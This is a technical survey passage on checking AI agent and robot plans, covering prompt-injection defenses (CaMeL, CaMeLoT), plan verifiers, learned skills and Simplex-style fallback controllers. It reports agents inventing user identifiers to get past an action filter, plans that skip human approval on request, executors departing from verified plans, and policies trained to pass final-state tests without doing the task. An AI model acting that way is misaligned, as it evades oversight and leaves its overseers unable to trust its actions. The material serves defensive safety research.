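Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives a different reason for checking plans, which is to get assurance "without the need to trust the AI". Java similarly verifies that a compiled program respects memory and access rules before running it, whoever compiled it. An agent's plan needs the same treatment because the model may have followed a hostile instruction in a tool's description or found a loophole in its task. This reason still applies as planners improve. A more skilled planner pursuing an outcome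 the rules were meant to prevent is better at writing plans that pass, so the validator's specification has to be more complete.

Meijer shows how a specification can fall short. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans a single call that deletes every file ending in .txt. The specification for the task requires only that the two files be gone afterwards:

$$\text{foo.txt} \notin \text{files} \;\wedge\; \text{bar.txt} \notin \text{files}$$

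The plan meets it, but there is no *frame condition*, a statement of what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool, that files not matching the pattern remain. This isn't enough to reject the plan, since the tool works as described and the two files are gone. The task needs its own frame condition, that every file other than these two remains. The validator can then use the tool's condition to prove that a plan with two separate deletions is correct.

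### How CaMeLoT checks a plan

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that protects agents from hostile instructions in the data they read. CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, extracts values from untrusted content such as emails. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a Python rule uses these records to allow or deny the call.

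A hostile email can therefore change the value of a variable but cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL's rules cover one call at a time, though, and only while the plan is running. CaMeLoT adds a check between writing the plan and running it:

1. A parser divides the program into tool calls, plain assignments, branches and loops.
2. CaMeLoT labels each variable by origin. Fixed text in the program is *trusted*, parameters of the user's request are *user*, results from outside tools are *untrusted*, and output from the quarantined model is *qllm*. The labels are ordered $\text{trusted} < \text{user} < \text{untrusted} < \text{qllm}$, and a value computed from several others takes the highest label among them.
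3. CaMeLoT builds a finite-state machine with a state for each point in the program. At a branch the machine may go either way, and at a loop it may repeat or leave. Each state carries the facts that the rules mention, such as which tool the plan calls there and whether an argument is *tainted*, meaning that its label is untrusted or qllm.
4. nuXmv, a model checker, tests the rules on every path through the machine.
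5. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a *counterexample*, a path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT describes this path in words and asks the privileged model to repair the plan. The loop ends when a plan passes or the permitted number of repairs runs out.

The rules are formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes all the paths that could follow from a state. $\mathbf{AG}\,\varphi$ means $\varphi$ holds in every state on every path. $\mathbf{AF}\,\varphi$ means every path eventually reaches a state where $\varphi$ holds. $\mathbf{AX}\,\varphi$ means $\varphi$ holds in every possible next state, and $\mathbf{A}[\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi]$ means that on every path, $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ becomes true.

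#### Sending Bob a message

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to tell Bob about a meeting. Its plan has three calls:

| State | Call | What CaMeLoT records |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | Read the messages in a chat channel | The messages are untrusted |
| $s_1$ | Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them | The address is qllm |
| $s_2$ | Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | The recipient is tainted |

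The plan has no branches or loops, so the machine has a single path, which passes through these three states in order. The rule for direct messages is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_direct\_message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted})$$

In $s_2$ the plan sends a message to an untrusted recipient, so nuXmv returns the path to $s_2$ as a counterexample. This is a real danger because anyone who can post in the channel could give a false address for Bob.

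A repaired plan must get the address from another source to pass. If the user's request contains the address, the privileged model can write it into the program as fixed text, which CaMeLoT labels as trusted. But an address the model made up would get the same label. CaMeLoT's rules about origin therefore protect against hostile data but not against a hostile planner, and the counterexample would show such a planner exactly which label to change. This limit fits CaMeL's threat model, in which the planner's prompts are trusted. A designer who doesn't trust the planner needs a rule about the value itself, such as a list of permitted recipients.

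#### What it covered and what it blocked

Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce CaMeL's rules for the Slack, banking, travel and office work parts of the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of the 28 rules before execution. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

They then ran both systems on the same 97 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans:

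| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan and it worked | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan but it did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT's run succeeded | 9 |
| Only CaMeL's run succeeded | 7 |

Excluding the 22 failures, the systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan for a reason that appeared only during the run. Six of the seven tasks where only CaMeL succeeded were office work, probably because CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted whenever it can't determine the value's origin in advance. For example, a calendar entry is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the plan doesn't show who wrote it.

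None of these tasks included an attack, so the 17 plans that both systems blocked were for legitimate requests. Plan repair was switched off except for unsupported code, so some of those plans might have passed after a repair.

The second experiment used rules that CaMeL can't express. The safe plan retrieves a security alert, checks the sender, scans the attachments, confirms which computer is affected, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the computer and resolves the ticket. For each of seven rules, the researchers wrote a faulty version of this plan.

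| Rule (names shortened) | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{A}[\neg\text{isolate}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{host\_confirmed}]$ | Isolates the computer before confirming it |
| $\mathbf{AG}(\text{strong\_action} \Rightarrow \text{approval\_requested})$ | Isolates without requesting approval |
| $\mathbf{AF}(\text{isolate})$ | Never isolates |
| $\mathbf{AG}(\text{open\_ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve} \vee \text{escalate}))$ | Leaves the ticket open |
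| $\mathbf{AG}(\text{scan} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AX}\,\neg\text{isolate})$ | Isolates immediately after the scan |
| $\mathbf{AG}(\text{strong\_action} \Rightarrow \text{ticket\_opened})$ | Acts before opening a ticket |
| $\mathbf{AG}(\text{block\_ip} \Rightarrow \neg\text{ip\_tainted})$ | Blocks a network address that came from the quarantined model |

CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught only the last. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL, so the comparison is little evidence about CaMeL's quality. But the result confirms that the translation from program to state machine preserves order and later obligations. CaMeLoT also caught all four faulty plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to requests such as "skip approval because time is short".

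The second rule is weaker than its description, "human approval before strong action". The formula requires only that the plan request approval. The safe plan never checks the answer, so unless the approval tool itself halts the run, the agent would isolate the computer even after a refusal. CaMeLoT could not verify such a check anyway, because its model leaves out the conditions on branches, which makes "isolate if approved" and "isolate if refused" the same plan.

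A third experiment covered requirements from the user's request. A language model chose from ten fixed forms, such as "A requires a later B", and ordinary code turned each choice into a formula. All the formulas were well formed. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly, only 182 of its 655 formulas were valid. A well-formed formula can still express the wrong requirement. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks.

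### Why the plan language matters so much

No program can determine in general whether an arbitrary Python program will ever call a particular tool. CaMeLoT can determine this for CaMeL programs only because CaMeL's Python leaves out constructs such as unrestricted while-loops, and because programs can affect the outside world only by calling named tools. If one of those tools ran any script it was given, the state machine would contain a single state for "run script", and no rule could cover what the script did.

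The language also separates instructions from data before the validator checks any rules. The result of a tool call goes into a variable, and the interpreter never treats a variable as a new step. Meijer compares this to the standard defence against SQL injection, in which a database receives commands and user input separately.

The restrictions have a drawback when a plan contains loops. CaMeLoT's machine may repeat a loop any number of times, which covers every real run but also some impossible ones. In the model, a plan that loops over five emails could loop forever, which would break any rule that something must happen after the loop. To avoid this, the model has to bound the loop or exclude endless repetition.

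The larger drawback is that some tasks have steps nobody can list in advance. In the Progent example of Alice's emailed to-do list, the planner can't write the steps until the agent has opened the email, and a plan written after that is shaped by untrusted text. Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents plan as they go, while static checks need a finite plan fixed in advance. The verified systems in their survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

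### When the executor can leave the plan

A proof about a plan applies to the run only if the executor can do nothing but follow the plan. CaMeL's interpreter meets this condition because it runs the same program that CaMeLoT checked. In other systems, a language model carries out the plan and may depart from it.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, measured the difference. Their planner writes a plan as a graph of steps with conditions on the branches, and Dafny, a program verifier, checks it against the rules. In their example, an airline agent has to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the booking, computes its age and cancels if it is at most 24 hours old. One of the airline's rules also requires a check that the customer has not flown yet:

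$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\ \ c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{reservation} = c.\text{reservation} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Here $c' \prec c$ means that call $c'$ comes before call $c$. No path in the plan contains the earlier check, so Dafny rejects the plan before any tool runs. Unlike CaMeLoT's approval rule, this rule also requires the check to return the right answer, and a plan can meet it only by branching on the check's result.

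He and colleagues then added the parts of their system one at a time on 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success without violations, GPT and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 | 44%, 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 24 | 46%, 32% |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 12 | 22 | 50%, 38% |
| Check on every call added | 0 | 0 | 60%, 62% |

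Verifying the plan removed only three violations with either model. Some plans were only partly verified, because after eight retries the system goes ahead with the best plan it has. But with sub-plans and up to eight retries each time, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan 65 of the 68 times it had to plan, and the agent still committed 12 violations. Most of these probably happened because the executor departed from the plan.

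The zero violation counts hold by construction, like those in the study by Hong and colleagues, because an action filter enforces the same rules that define a violation. The plan helps the agent finish the task, since a blocked agent can look up what to do next. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best of four alternatives. It also cost more than twice as much per task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a filter without such guidance blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past a block. The survey by Dantas and colleagues gives its lowest grade of certainty to most of its main findings, which rest on one or two studies each.

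Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the executor may make only the calls that the plan allows at the current step. The proof then covers the run, provided the tools behave as described. But if a customer asks for a cancellation and also wants to look up another booking, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan. Normal mode allows the lookup, but the safety guarantee then comes from the filter instead of the plan.

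*TraceFix* (Xia, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with several agents working together. A model checker verifies the agents' coordination protocol, and the system then writes it into their prompts. A monitor rejects coordination steps that don't fit the protocol's structure. Verified protocols cut the share of runs in which agents got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. The remaining cases occurred in tests that included deliberately injected faults, even though the model checker had approved the protocol.

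Even an executor that follows the plan exactly needs checks during the run. CaMeL still enforces the six rules that CaMeLoT can't settle in advance. Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's description and stops if they disagree, because the proof relied on that description. In the delivery example, the truck would have to check that the road is open before it leaves. A designer who validates plans therefore still needs an action filter for every rule that depends on facts that can only be checked during the run.

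### When the validator's verdict is learned

Writing formulas takes expertise, so Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, trained a validator that accepts rules in plain language. A language model, the interpreter, reads a robot's plan and a rule, decides whether the plan complies and explains why. A small neural network then uses the plan and the explanation to predict whether a model checker would agree with the interpreter. If it predicts disagreement, RepV reverses the verdict. The training data were 400 plans that a model checker had labelled. (RepV calls a plan "safe" when the interpreter and the model checker agree, even if they agree that the plan breaks the rule.)

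RepV is useful where nobody can write the formula, but its verdicts are sometimes wrong. They matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, and at least 90% of the time for a legged robot and a drone, which were not in the training data.

RepV also gives each verdict a probability, which Yang and colleagues call a probabilistic guarantee. The network places each plan in a ten-dimensional space, where agreements and disagreements form two clusters. If $d$ is the distance from a new plan to the nearest cluster's centre, the probability is the share of calibration plans within distance $d$ of that centre that belong to the cluster. A plan at the edge of a cluster therefore gets the average for all the plans closer to the centre. In the paper's example, RepV gave a probability of 97.1% that the interpreter was wrong, and the model checker confirmed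 that it was. But the plan was almost as close to the other cluster, at a distance of 1.25 rather than 1.10, so 97.1% was probably too high for a plan in that position.

The probability also assumes that new plans come from the same distribution as the 400 calibration plans, so a different planner could invalidate it. Yang and colleagues change the planner themselves by fine-tuning it on plans that RepV scores highly. In their tests, this raised compliance, as judged by the model checker, by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the planner had learned to follow the rules better and not merely to produce plans that RepV scores highly. But the old calibration no longer applies to the new planner, and further training on the same score would also reward any plan that RepV wrongly accepts.

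## Letting a symbolic planner direct learned skills

A plan validator checks plans that a language model wrote. A designer can instead have a symbolic planner write the plan and use learned policies only to carry out its steps. Robotics researchers call a policy for one kind of step, such as picking up an object, a *skill*. In *task and motion planning*, one search looks for the steps and another for physical motions that achieve them. Similarly, in SDRL (symbolic deep reinforcement learning), a planner assigns subtasks to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

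The symbolic layer in these designs acts only between skills. While a skill runs, its motor commands reach the robot unchecked unless the designer adds an action filter.

### One task, from plan to replanning

An *operator* tells the planner what a skill does. Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, define it like an action in the delivery-truck example, with the addition of a controller that carries it out. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, use three operators to describe a robot that carries things between places:

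| Operator | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from one place to another | Robot is at the first place | Robot is at the second place | Robot is at the first place |
| Pick up an object at a place | Robot and object are there, and the hand is free | Robot holds the object | Object is at that place, hand is free |
| Place an object at a place | Robot is there and holds the object | Object is at that place, hand is free | Robot holds the object |

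Suppose the robot is at the door, a cup is on the table, and the goal is to have the cup on the shelf. The planner finds four steps: move to the table, pick up the cup, move to the shelf, place the cup. After each step, a *labelling function* turns the sensor readings into facts.

The first two steps work. On the way to the shelf, the cup slips from the robot's hand and lands on the floor. The robot still reaches the shelf, so the move has its stated effect, but "robot holds the cup" is now false and the last step cannot start. The planner searches again from the observed facts and finds a new plan to move to the cup, pick it up, move to the shelf, and place it, which works only because the cup did not break.

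Replanning can determine whether an agent succeeds at all. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated environments, objects jump to new positions at random. Two planners never succeeded there when they kept to their first plan or strategy, but succeeded in 59% and 51% of runs when they replanned. Chen and colleagues' own system, BISON, succeeded in 62%. It learns rules such as "if the hand is free and the object is elsewhere, go to the object", so it can choose the next step from the current facts without a new search.

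### What the plan guarantees

The planner's guarantee is that the plan reaches the goal if every skill finishes, has its modelled effect, and has no other effect that matters. Kumar and colleagues' definition of *necessary* facts makes the last condition precise. Let $g$ be the goal, and let $P_i$ and $E^+_i$ be the preconditions of step $i$ and the facts it makes true. The facts that must hold after step $i$ of an $n$-step plan are

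$$\alpha_n = g, \qquad \alpha_i = P_{i+1} \cup (\alpha_{i+1} \setminus E^{+}_{i+1})$$

An effect matters if it makes one of these facts false. The proof is by induction. Suppose all of $\alpha_{i-1}$ is true when step $i$ begins. This set includes the step's preconditions, so the skill can start. By assumption, the skill makes $E^+_i$ true and leaves the rest of $\alpha_i$ true, so all of $\alpha_i$ holds when it ends. After the last step, the goal holds.

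For the cup, the assumption comes to this:

| Step | The skill must make true | The skill must leave true |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the table | Robot is at the table | Cup is on the table, hand is free |
| Pick up the cup | Robot holds the cup | Robot is at the table |
| Move to the shelf | Robot is at the shelf | Robot holds the cup |
| Place the cup | Cup is on the shelf | Nothing |

The slip broke the condition in the third row. The guarantee covers only the conditions the plan needs. A glass next to the cup appears nowhere in the table, so the arm could knock it to the floor during the second step and the plan would still reach its goal. The guarantee is also not policy-independent, because its main assumption is about how the learned skills behave.

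### Why a valid plan may have no way to be carried out

A hierarchy of plans has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the task has a concrete solution, every abstract plan can be refined into a concrete solution without changing the abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, gave conditions that guarantee it. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call the property a strong requirement that is seldom met in practice. In their experiments, planning in the abstract first saved effort only when most abstract plans could be refined. Otherwise, it sometimes slowed the search.

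*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Models for Bilevel Planning* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must put a red block entirely inside a blue region. The symbolic plan has one step, which is to place the block there. If a green block is slightly too close, every precondition of that step holds, but no position for the red block works. The robot then needs a four-step plan that moves the green block first.

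The plan fails because predicates leave out geometry. "Cup on the table" is true of both a cup in the open and a cup wedged behind a pan. Downward refinement requires a suitable action to exist in *every* state that meets an operator's preconditions. Chitnis and colleagues assume only that one exists in *some* state, and point out that systems in which a planner directs learned skills usually assume the stronger condition.

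A learned skill may also fail in a state where a better one would succeed. Chen and colleagues trained BISON on tasks with three objects and tested it with up to ten. It succeeded in 79% of runs on average, and its failures often occurred when a skill reached situations unlike those in its training data. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee that the skills generalise. Small failure rates also compound over a long plan. If each of ten steps works with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

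*Bilevel planning* handles unrefinable plans by searching over both symbolic plans and the motions that carry them out. In Chitnis and colleagues' version, one neural network proposes a motion for each step and another predicts the result. If the predicted facts differ from those in the symbolic plan, the system tries other motions. After enough failures, it moves to the next symbolic plan. This reduces the number of plans that fail on the robot, but the predictions are learned and can be wrong.

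A full proof would also need a description of the skills. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives conditions under which conclusions about an abstract plan carry over to its execution, but it assumes a logical description of the low level and a program for each abstract action. A neural skill normally has neither.

### Side effects that the operator leaves out

Suppose the designer trains the pick skill with a reward for picking up the cup quickly. Reaching around the glass takes six seconds, and pushing through it takes four. A weak skill that can't do either reliably will often fail, and the planner will detect that the hand is empty. A stronger skill can do both, and the reward favours pushing because it is faster. The planner then detects that the robot is holding the cup, which is the only effect the operator specifies.

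A stronger skill can produce a wider range of motions, so it has more ways to achieve an effect. To bring the cup closer, it might tip the tray or drag the tablecloth. The operator accepts all of these, and training for speed or success selects among them without accounting for anything the reward omits.

Simulating the plan first may not reveal the problem. Chitnis and colleagues' neural model predicts changes only to the objects that the operator names and leaves all others unchanged. In the cup example, it would predict that the glass stays upright whatever the arm did. They add a separate learned model that predicts failures such as collisions, so only that model could predict the arm knocking the glass over.

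Robot policies sometimes reach goals in unsafe ways. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 200 simulated household tasks, including some where an arm must fetch one item from a crowded table without toppling the others. A monitor checks every step against the safety rule but never intervenes. Four fine-tuned policies broke the rule in between 6% and 21% of their successful runs. Two of them completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but broke the rule in 23.8% and 17.5% of all runs, respectively. No symbolic planner directs these policies, but completing a task corresponds to achieving a skill's effect.

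In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) monitored seven policies on 90 simulated tasks. They counted violations per opportunity, such as a grasp or release, so that a policy doesn't score better just by doing less. On food-plating tasks, the rate was about 0.10 in successful runs and 0.06 in all runs, which suggests that unsafe contact sometimes helped the robot finish.

The evidence is mixed on whether better policies are more dangerous overall. On one of Huang and colleagues' two task collections, more successful policies had far fewer violations per opportunity (a correlation of −0.99). On the more complex collection the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies this could be chance. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, goes further than these results support when it reports agreement among benchmarks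 that policies which complete more tasks are not safer.

Peng and colleagues' results show how both can happen. Among runs in which the arm touched a relevant object, fine-tuning one policy cut the share with violations from 54% to 21%. But the arm touched a relevant object in 84% of runs after fine-tuning, up from 41%, so the share of all runs with violations fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. For two other policies, that share rose.

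These experiments don't settle the argument about stronger skills, because Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on demonstrations that all obeyed the safety rules. Little in that training would have taught a policy the push. The danger is greater when training rewards the effect itself. Wan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a test of the final state learns to pass the test without doing the task, though researchers have so far shown this in language models, not robots.

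### Contracts, run-time tests and narrower skills

A designer can extend the operator into a *skill contract* by adding frame conditions, like those in Meijer's file-deletion example. For the cup, it might contain:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Robot is at the table, cup is on the table, hand is free |
| Effect | Robot holds the cup |
| Unchanged afterwards | Every other object is upright and within 1 cm of its earlier position |
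| True throughout | The arm never presses on anything with more than 5 newtons |

The last row is necessary because some violations leave no mark on the final state. In one group of ManiGuard tasks, the arm must close a jar before lifting it:

$$\neg\,\text{lifted}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}$$

The formula requires the jar to stay down until it is closed, or forever if it is never closed. If the arm lifts an open jar and closes it in the air, it violates the formula, but the final state can be the same as if it had complied.

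Ordinary skills change many harmless facts, so a rule that nothing may change except the listed effects would be too strict. When a robot moves towards one book, for example, several others may come within reach. Kumar and colleagues found that operators learned to predict every such change become too specific to reuse, so they learned operators that model only the changes needed for later steps. On a task of collecting and shelving books, planning with these operators solved 69% of test problems, while planning with operators from earlier methods solved none. Good planning operators therefore deliberately leave out most side effects, and the designer has to decide separately which facts a skill must not change.

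Huang and colleagues reduce this work by writing rules about properties instead of objects. They assign 60 properties, such as "fragile", to 262 kinds of object and fixture, so one rule can cover everything fragile. The list still has to include the property that matters. Also, a contract by itself doesn't show that a neural skill obeys it.

Run-time tests can detect when a skill breaks its contract. The robot compares the observed facts with the contract after each skill, or continuously, and stops or replans if they differ. This requires a sensor for every protected fact. Huang and colleagues' monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate these from cameras and force sensors. A test that runs only after the skill also can't prevent damage during it, such as a broken glass.

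Predicting the outcome beforehand avoids that delay, but the prediction may be least accurate for the outcomes that matter most. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) uses a separate learned model to check symbolic plans before execution. The model's training data came from random exploration, which seldom produced the changes that long tasks depend on. Accidents are probably rare in such data too.

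A designer can also make the skill narrower. A pick skill that only descends slowly from above, and does not start if anything is within 5 cm of its path, has few ways to reach the cup. Engineers can sometimes analyse such movements in advance. Wan and colleagues describe libraries in which engineers verify each manoeuvre by computing every state the robot could reach. These calculations rely on a model of the robot and are conservative, so a safe movement may fail verification.

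Narrow skills also make plans longer, since the robot has to move the glass before it can pick up the cup. If a ten-step plan becomes a twenty-step plan, each step must work with probability 0.975 instead of 0.95 to keep the chance of finishing at about 60%. Narrow skills may well be that much more reliable, but the designer has to measure whether they are.

### When a language model writes the robot's program

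Language models can also take the planner's place and write a program that calls the skills. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, built a system called NeSyRo that checks such programs before the robot runs them:

1. A language model turns the user's instruction into a specification and a Python program.
2. An SMT solver checks the program against the specification and returns any errors for correction.
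3. For each skill call, a symbolic planner gives a score of 1 if the call is feasible given what the robot has observed, and 0 otherwise. A second language model estimates how plausible the call is. NeSyRo multiplies the two scores.
4. If the product is too low, the first model writes a *probe*, a short program that gathers missing information, for example by testing whether a drawer is locked. The probe goes through the same checks. NeSyRo then uses the new information to rewrite the skill call.

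Ahn and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm that lacked some relevant facts at the start. They also counted irreversible actions, after which the robot could no longer complete the task.

| System | Task success | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies, which runs the generated program without these checks | 10.6% | 53 |
| Code as Policies with a language-model review of the code | 10.6% | 29 |
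| NeSyRo | 57.5% | 7 |
| NeSyRo with all relevant facts supplied | 68.8% | 6 |

The symbolic check accounts for part of the gain. NeSyRo succeeded in 61.9% of simulated runs, but its success rate fell to 44.3% without the planner's score and to 37.1% without the language model's estimate. The checks also helped when a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, wrote the programs. On long simulated tasks, success rose from 45% with Code as Policies to 75% with NeSyRo.

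NeSyRo has the same weakness as VeriGuard because a language model writes both the specification and the program. If the model misreads "put the cup beside the plate" as "on the plate", the program will match the specification and both will be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out a similar gap in Code-as-Monitor, which has a model write code to monitor a robot. The system tests whether the code runs, but not whether it expresses what the task requires.

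NeSyRo's planner also relies on people to describe the skills in advance, and it cannot correct a skill that doesn't behave as described. In the tasks where the robot had to do something else first, such as turn on a light, it succeeded 20% of the time whether or not Ahn and colleagues supplied the missing facts, because the arm could not press the switch accurately enough.

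## Keeping a verified controller ready to take over

A learned skill can go wrong halfway through a movement, after the planner has finished its checks. To prepare for this, a designer can keep ready a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and give it control before the learned policy causes a violation. Engineers call this design the *Simplex architecture*. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, credit it to a 2001 paper by Sha, although *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it a few years earlier.

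The design has a learned policy that performs the task, a *fallback controller* that only keeps the system safe, and a switch that puts one of the two in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the wider term *runtime assurance* for methods that monitor a controller while it runs and override it when necessary.

### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

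Like a shield, the switch has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets every safety constraint. A set $R$ of admissible states is *recoverable* if the fallback controller, taking over from any state in $R$, keeps the system in $R$ from then on.

Suppose the switch checks the system at regular intervals. Let $\mathrm{Next}(s)$ contain every state the system could be in at any time up to the next check, for any action the actuators can produce and any disturbance the model allows. The switching condition is

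$$\text{the policy keeps control in } s \iff \mathrm{Next}(s) \subseteq R$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in $R$ at one check. If the policy keeps control, the system stays in $\mathrm{Next}(s)$ until the next check, and therefore in $R$. If the fallback has control, the system stays in $R$ by the definition of $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, and every state in $R$ is admissible. The proof holds for any learned policy because it assumes only that the policy's actions are within the range the actuators can produce.

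### A car that checks ten times a second

For example, a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres a second. The switch checks every 0.1 seconds, the policy can command an acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The recoverable set contains every state in which the free distance $d$ is at least $v^2/(2 \times 5)$.

The worst the policy can do before the next check is to accelerate as hard as possible. The car then covers

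$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.1^2 = 2.015 \text{ metres}$$

and ends the step at 20.3 metres a second. From that speed it needs

$$\frac{20.3^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 41.2 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The policy may therefore keep control only if more than about 43.2 metres is free.

Suppose the car has 43.5 metres free ahead of it and the policy accelerates fully. At the next check, 41.5 metres remain. Accelerating fully for another step would require 44.5 metres, so the fallback takes over and stops the car about 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

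Apart from the actuator limit, the calculation assumes nothing about the policy, so the verified controller would take over at the same point whether the policy was careless or trained to crash the car. The other assumptions are about the car and the road, but the policy can affect some of them. If it rides the brakes for several minutes, they may overheat and slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared. A car that hands over 43.2 metres from the obstacle would then hit it at about 12 metres a second. The engineer could add brake temperature to the state, so that the recoverable set shrinks as the brakes heat up.

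The car also has to know which space is free. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, prove a result for a robot in an unmapped, static place. The robot rejects any action that would prevent it from stopping within the space it has already found to be free, and discovering more free space later can't invalidate that stop. Other vehicles can move into free space, so they need different treatment. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the switch computes where the car and the other vehicles could be over a short period and hands over control if those regions meet.

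Hobbs and colleagues also give a version that tests the proposed action instead of the worst possible one. If the policy proposes holding the car's speed, the car travels 2 metres during the step and needs 40 to stop, so the policy can keep control down to 42 metres. This switch must intercept every command, so it has to sit below the policy, while a switch that uses only the state can sit beside it.

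### When the recoverable set is too hard to compute

For a car and a wall, $R$ is a one-line formula. Hsu and colleagues explain that the general numerical method for finding the largest safe set becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables.

An alternative is to test individual states during the run. At each check, the computer simulates one step of the proposed action followed by the fallback. The policy keeps control if the simulated run stays admissible and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. A car's backup set can be the states in which it is stationary. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback can fly in an obstacle-free circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations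 are more sensitive to noise.

With this method, even the fallback controller doesn't have to be verified. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof about the fallback with checks during the run. The general method works like this:

1. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands that should follow the policy's next action.
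2. A checker verifies that the sequence is safe and ends in the backup set.
3. If it passes, the system stores the sequence and lets the policy act.
4. If it fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed.

If the system starts with a stored safe sequence, it always has one available, so the fallback can be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that also use a stored safe sequence when a check runs out of time.

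A bad fallback still makes the system less useful, because the switch has to take control more often. A learned *monitor* is a more serious problem. Hsu and colleagues point out that the filter has no guarantee if a neural network estimates whether a state is safe and nothing verifies the estimate.

### Switching and filtering use the same safe set

Hsu and colleagues show that this switch and the action filters described earlier are two versions of one method. Both need a monitor $\Delta(x,u)$ for each state $x$ and action $u$. The monitor may return zero or more only if the system is safe now and the fallback could keep it safe after $u$, whatever disturbance occurs. The switching version is

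$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi(x) & \text{if } \Delta(x, \pi(x)) \ge 0 \\ \text{fallback}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The optimising version replaces the second line with the acceptable action closest to the policy's proposal, as a control barrier filter does. Hsu and colleagues prove that either version keeps the system safe for every policy if the fallback's action passes the monitor at the start. The filter only has to keep the fallback available, and may never run it.

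In the braking-car example, the barrier filter and the switch can both use the set where $d - v^2/10$ is zero or positive. At 20 metres a second, a barrier filter with $\gamma = 1$ per second forbids acceleration at 60 metres and requires half braking at 50. The switch does not intervene until about 43 metres, then brakes fully. The switch is easier to verify, but repeated hard interventions can wear out the actuators and are unpleasant for passengers. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), a study of assisted race driving, found that a filter designed around the driver intervened more smoothly than one that acts only at the last moment, and gave drivers a greater sense of control.

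### Aircraft that take control from the pilot

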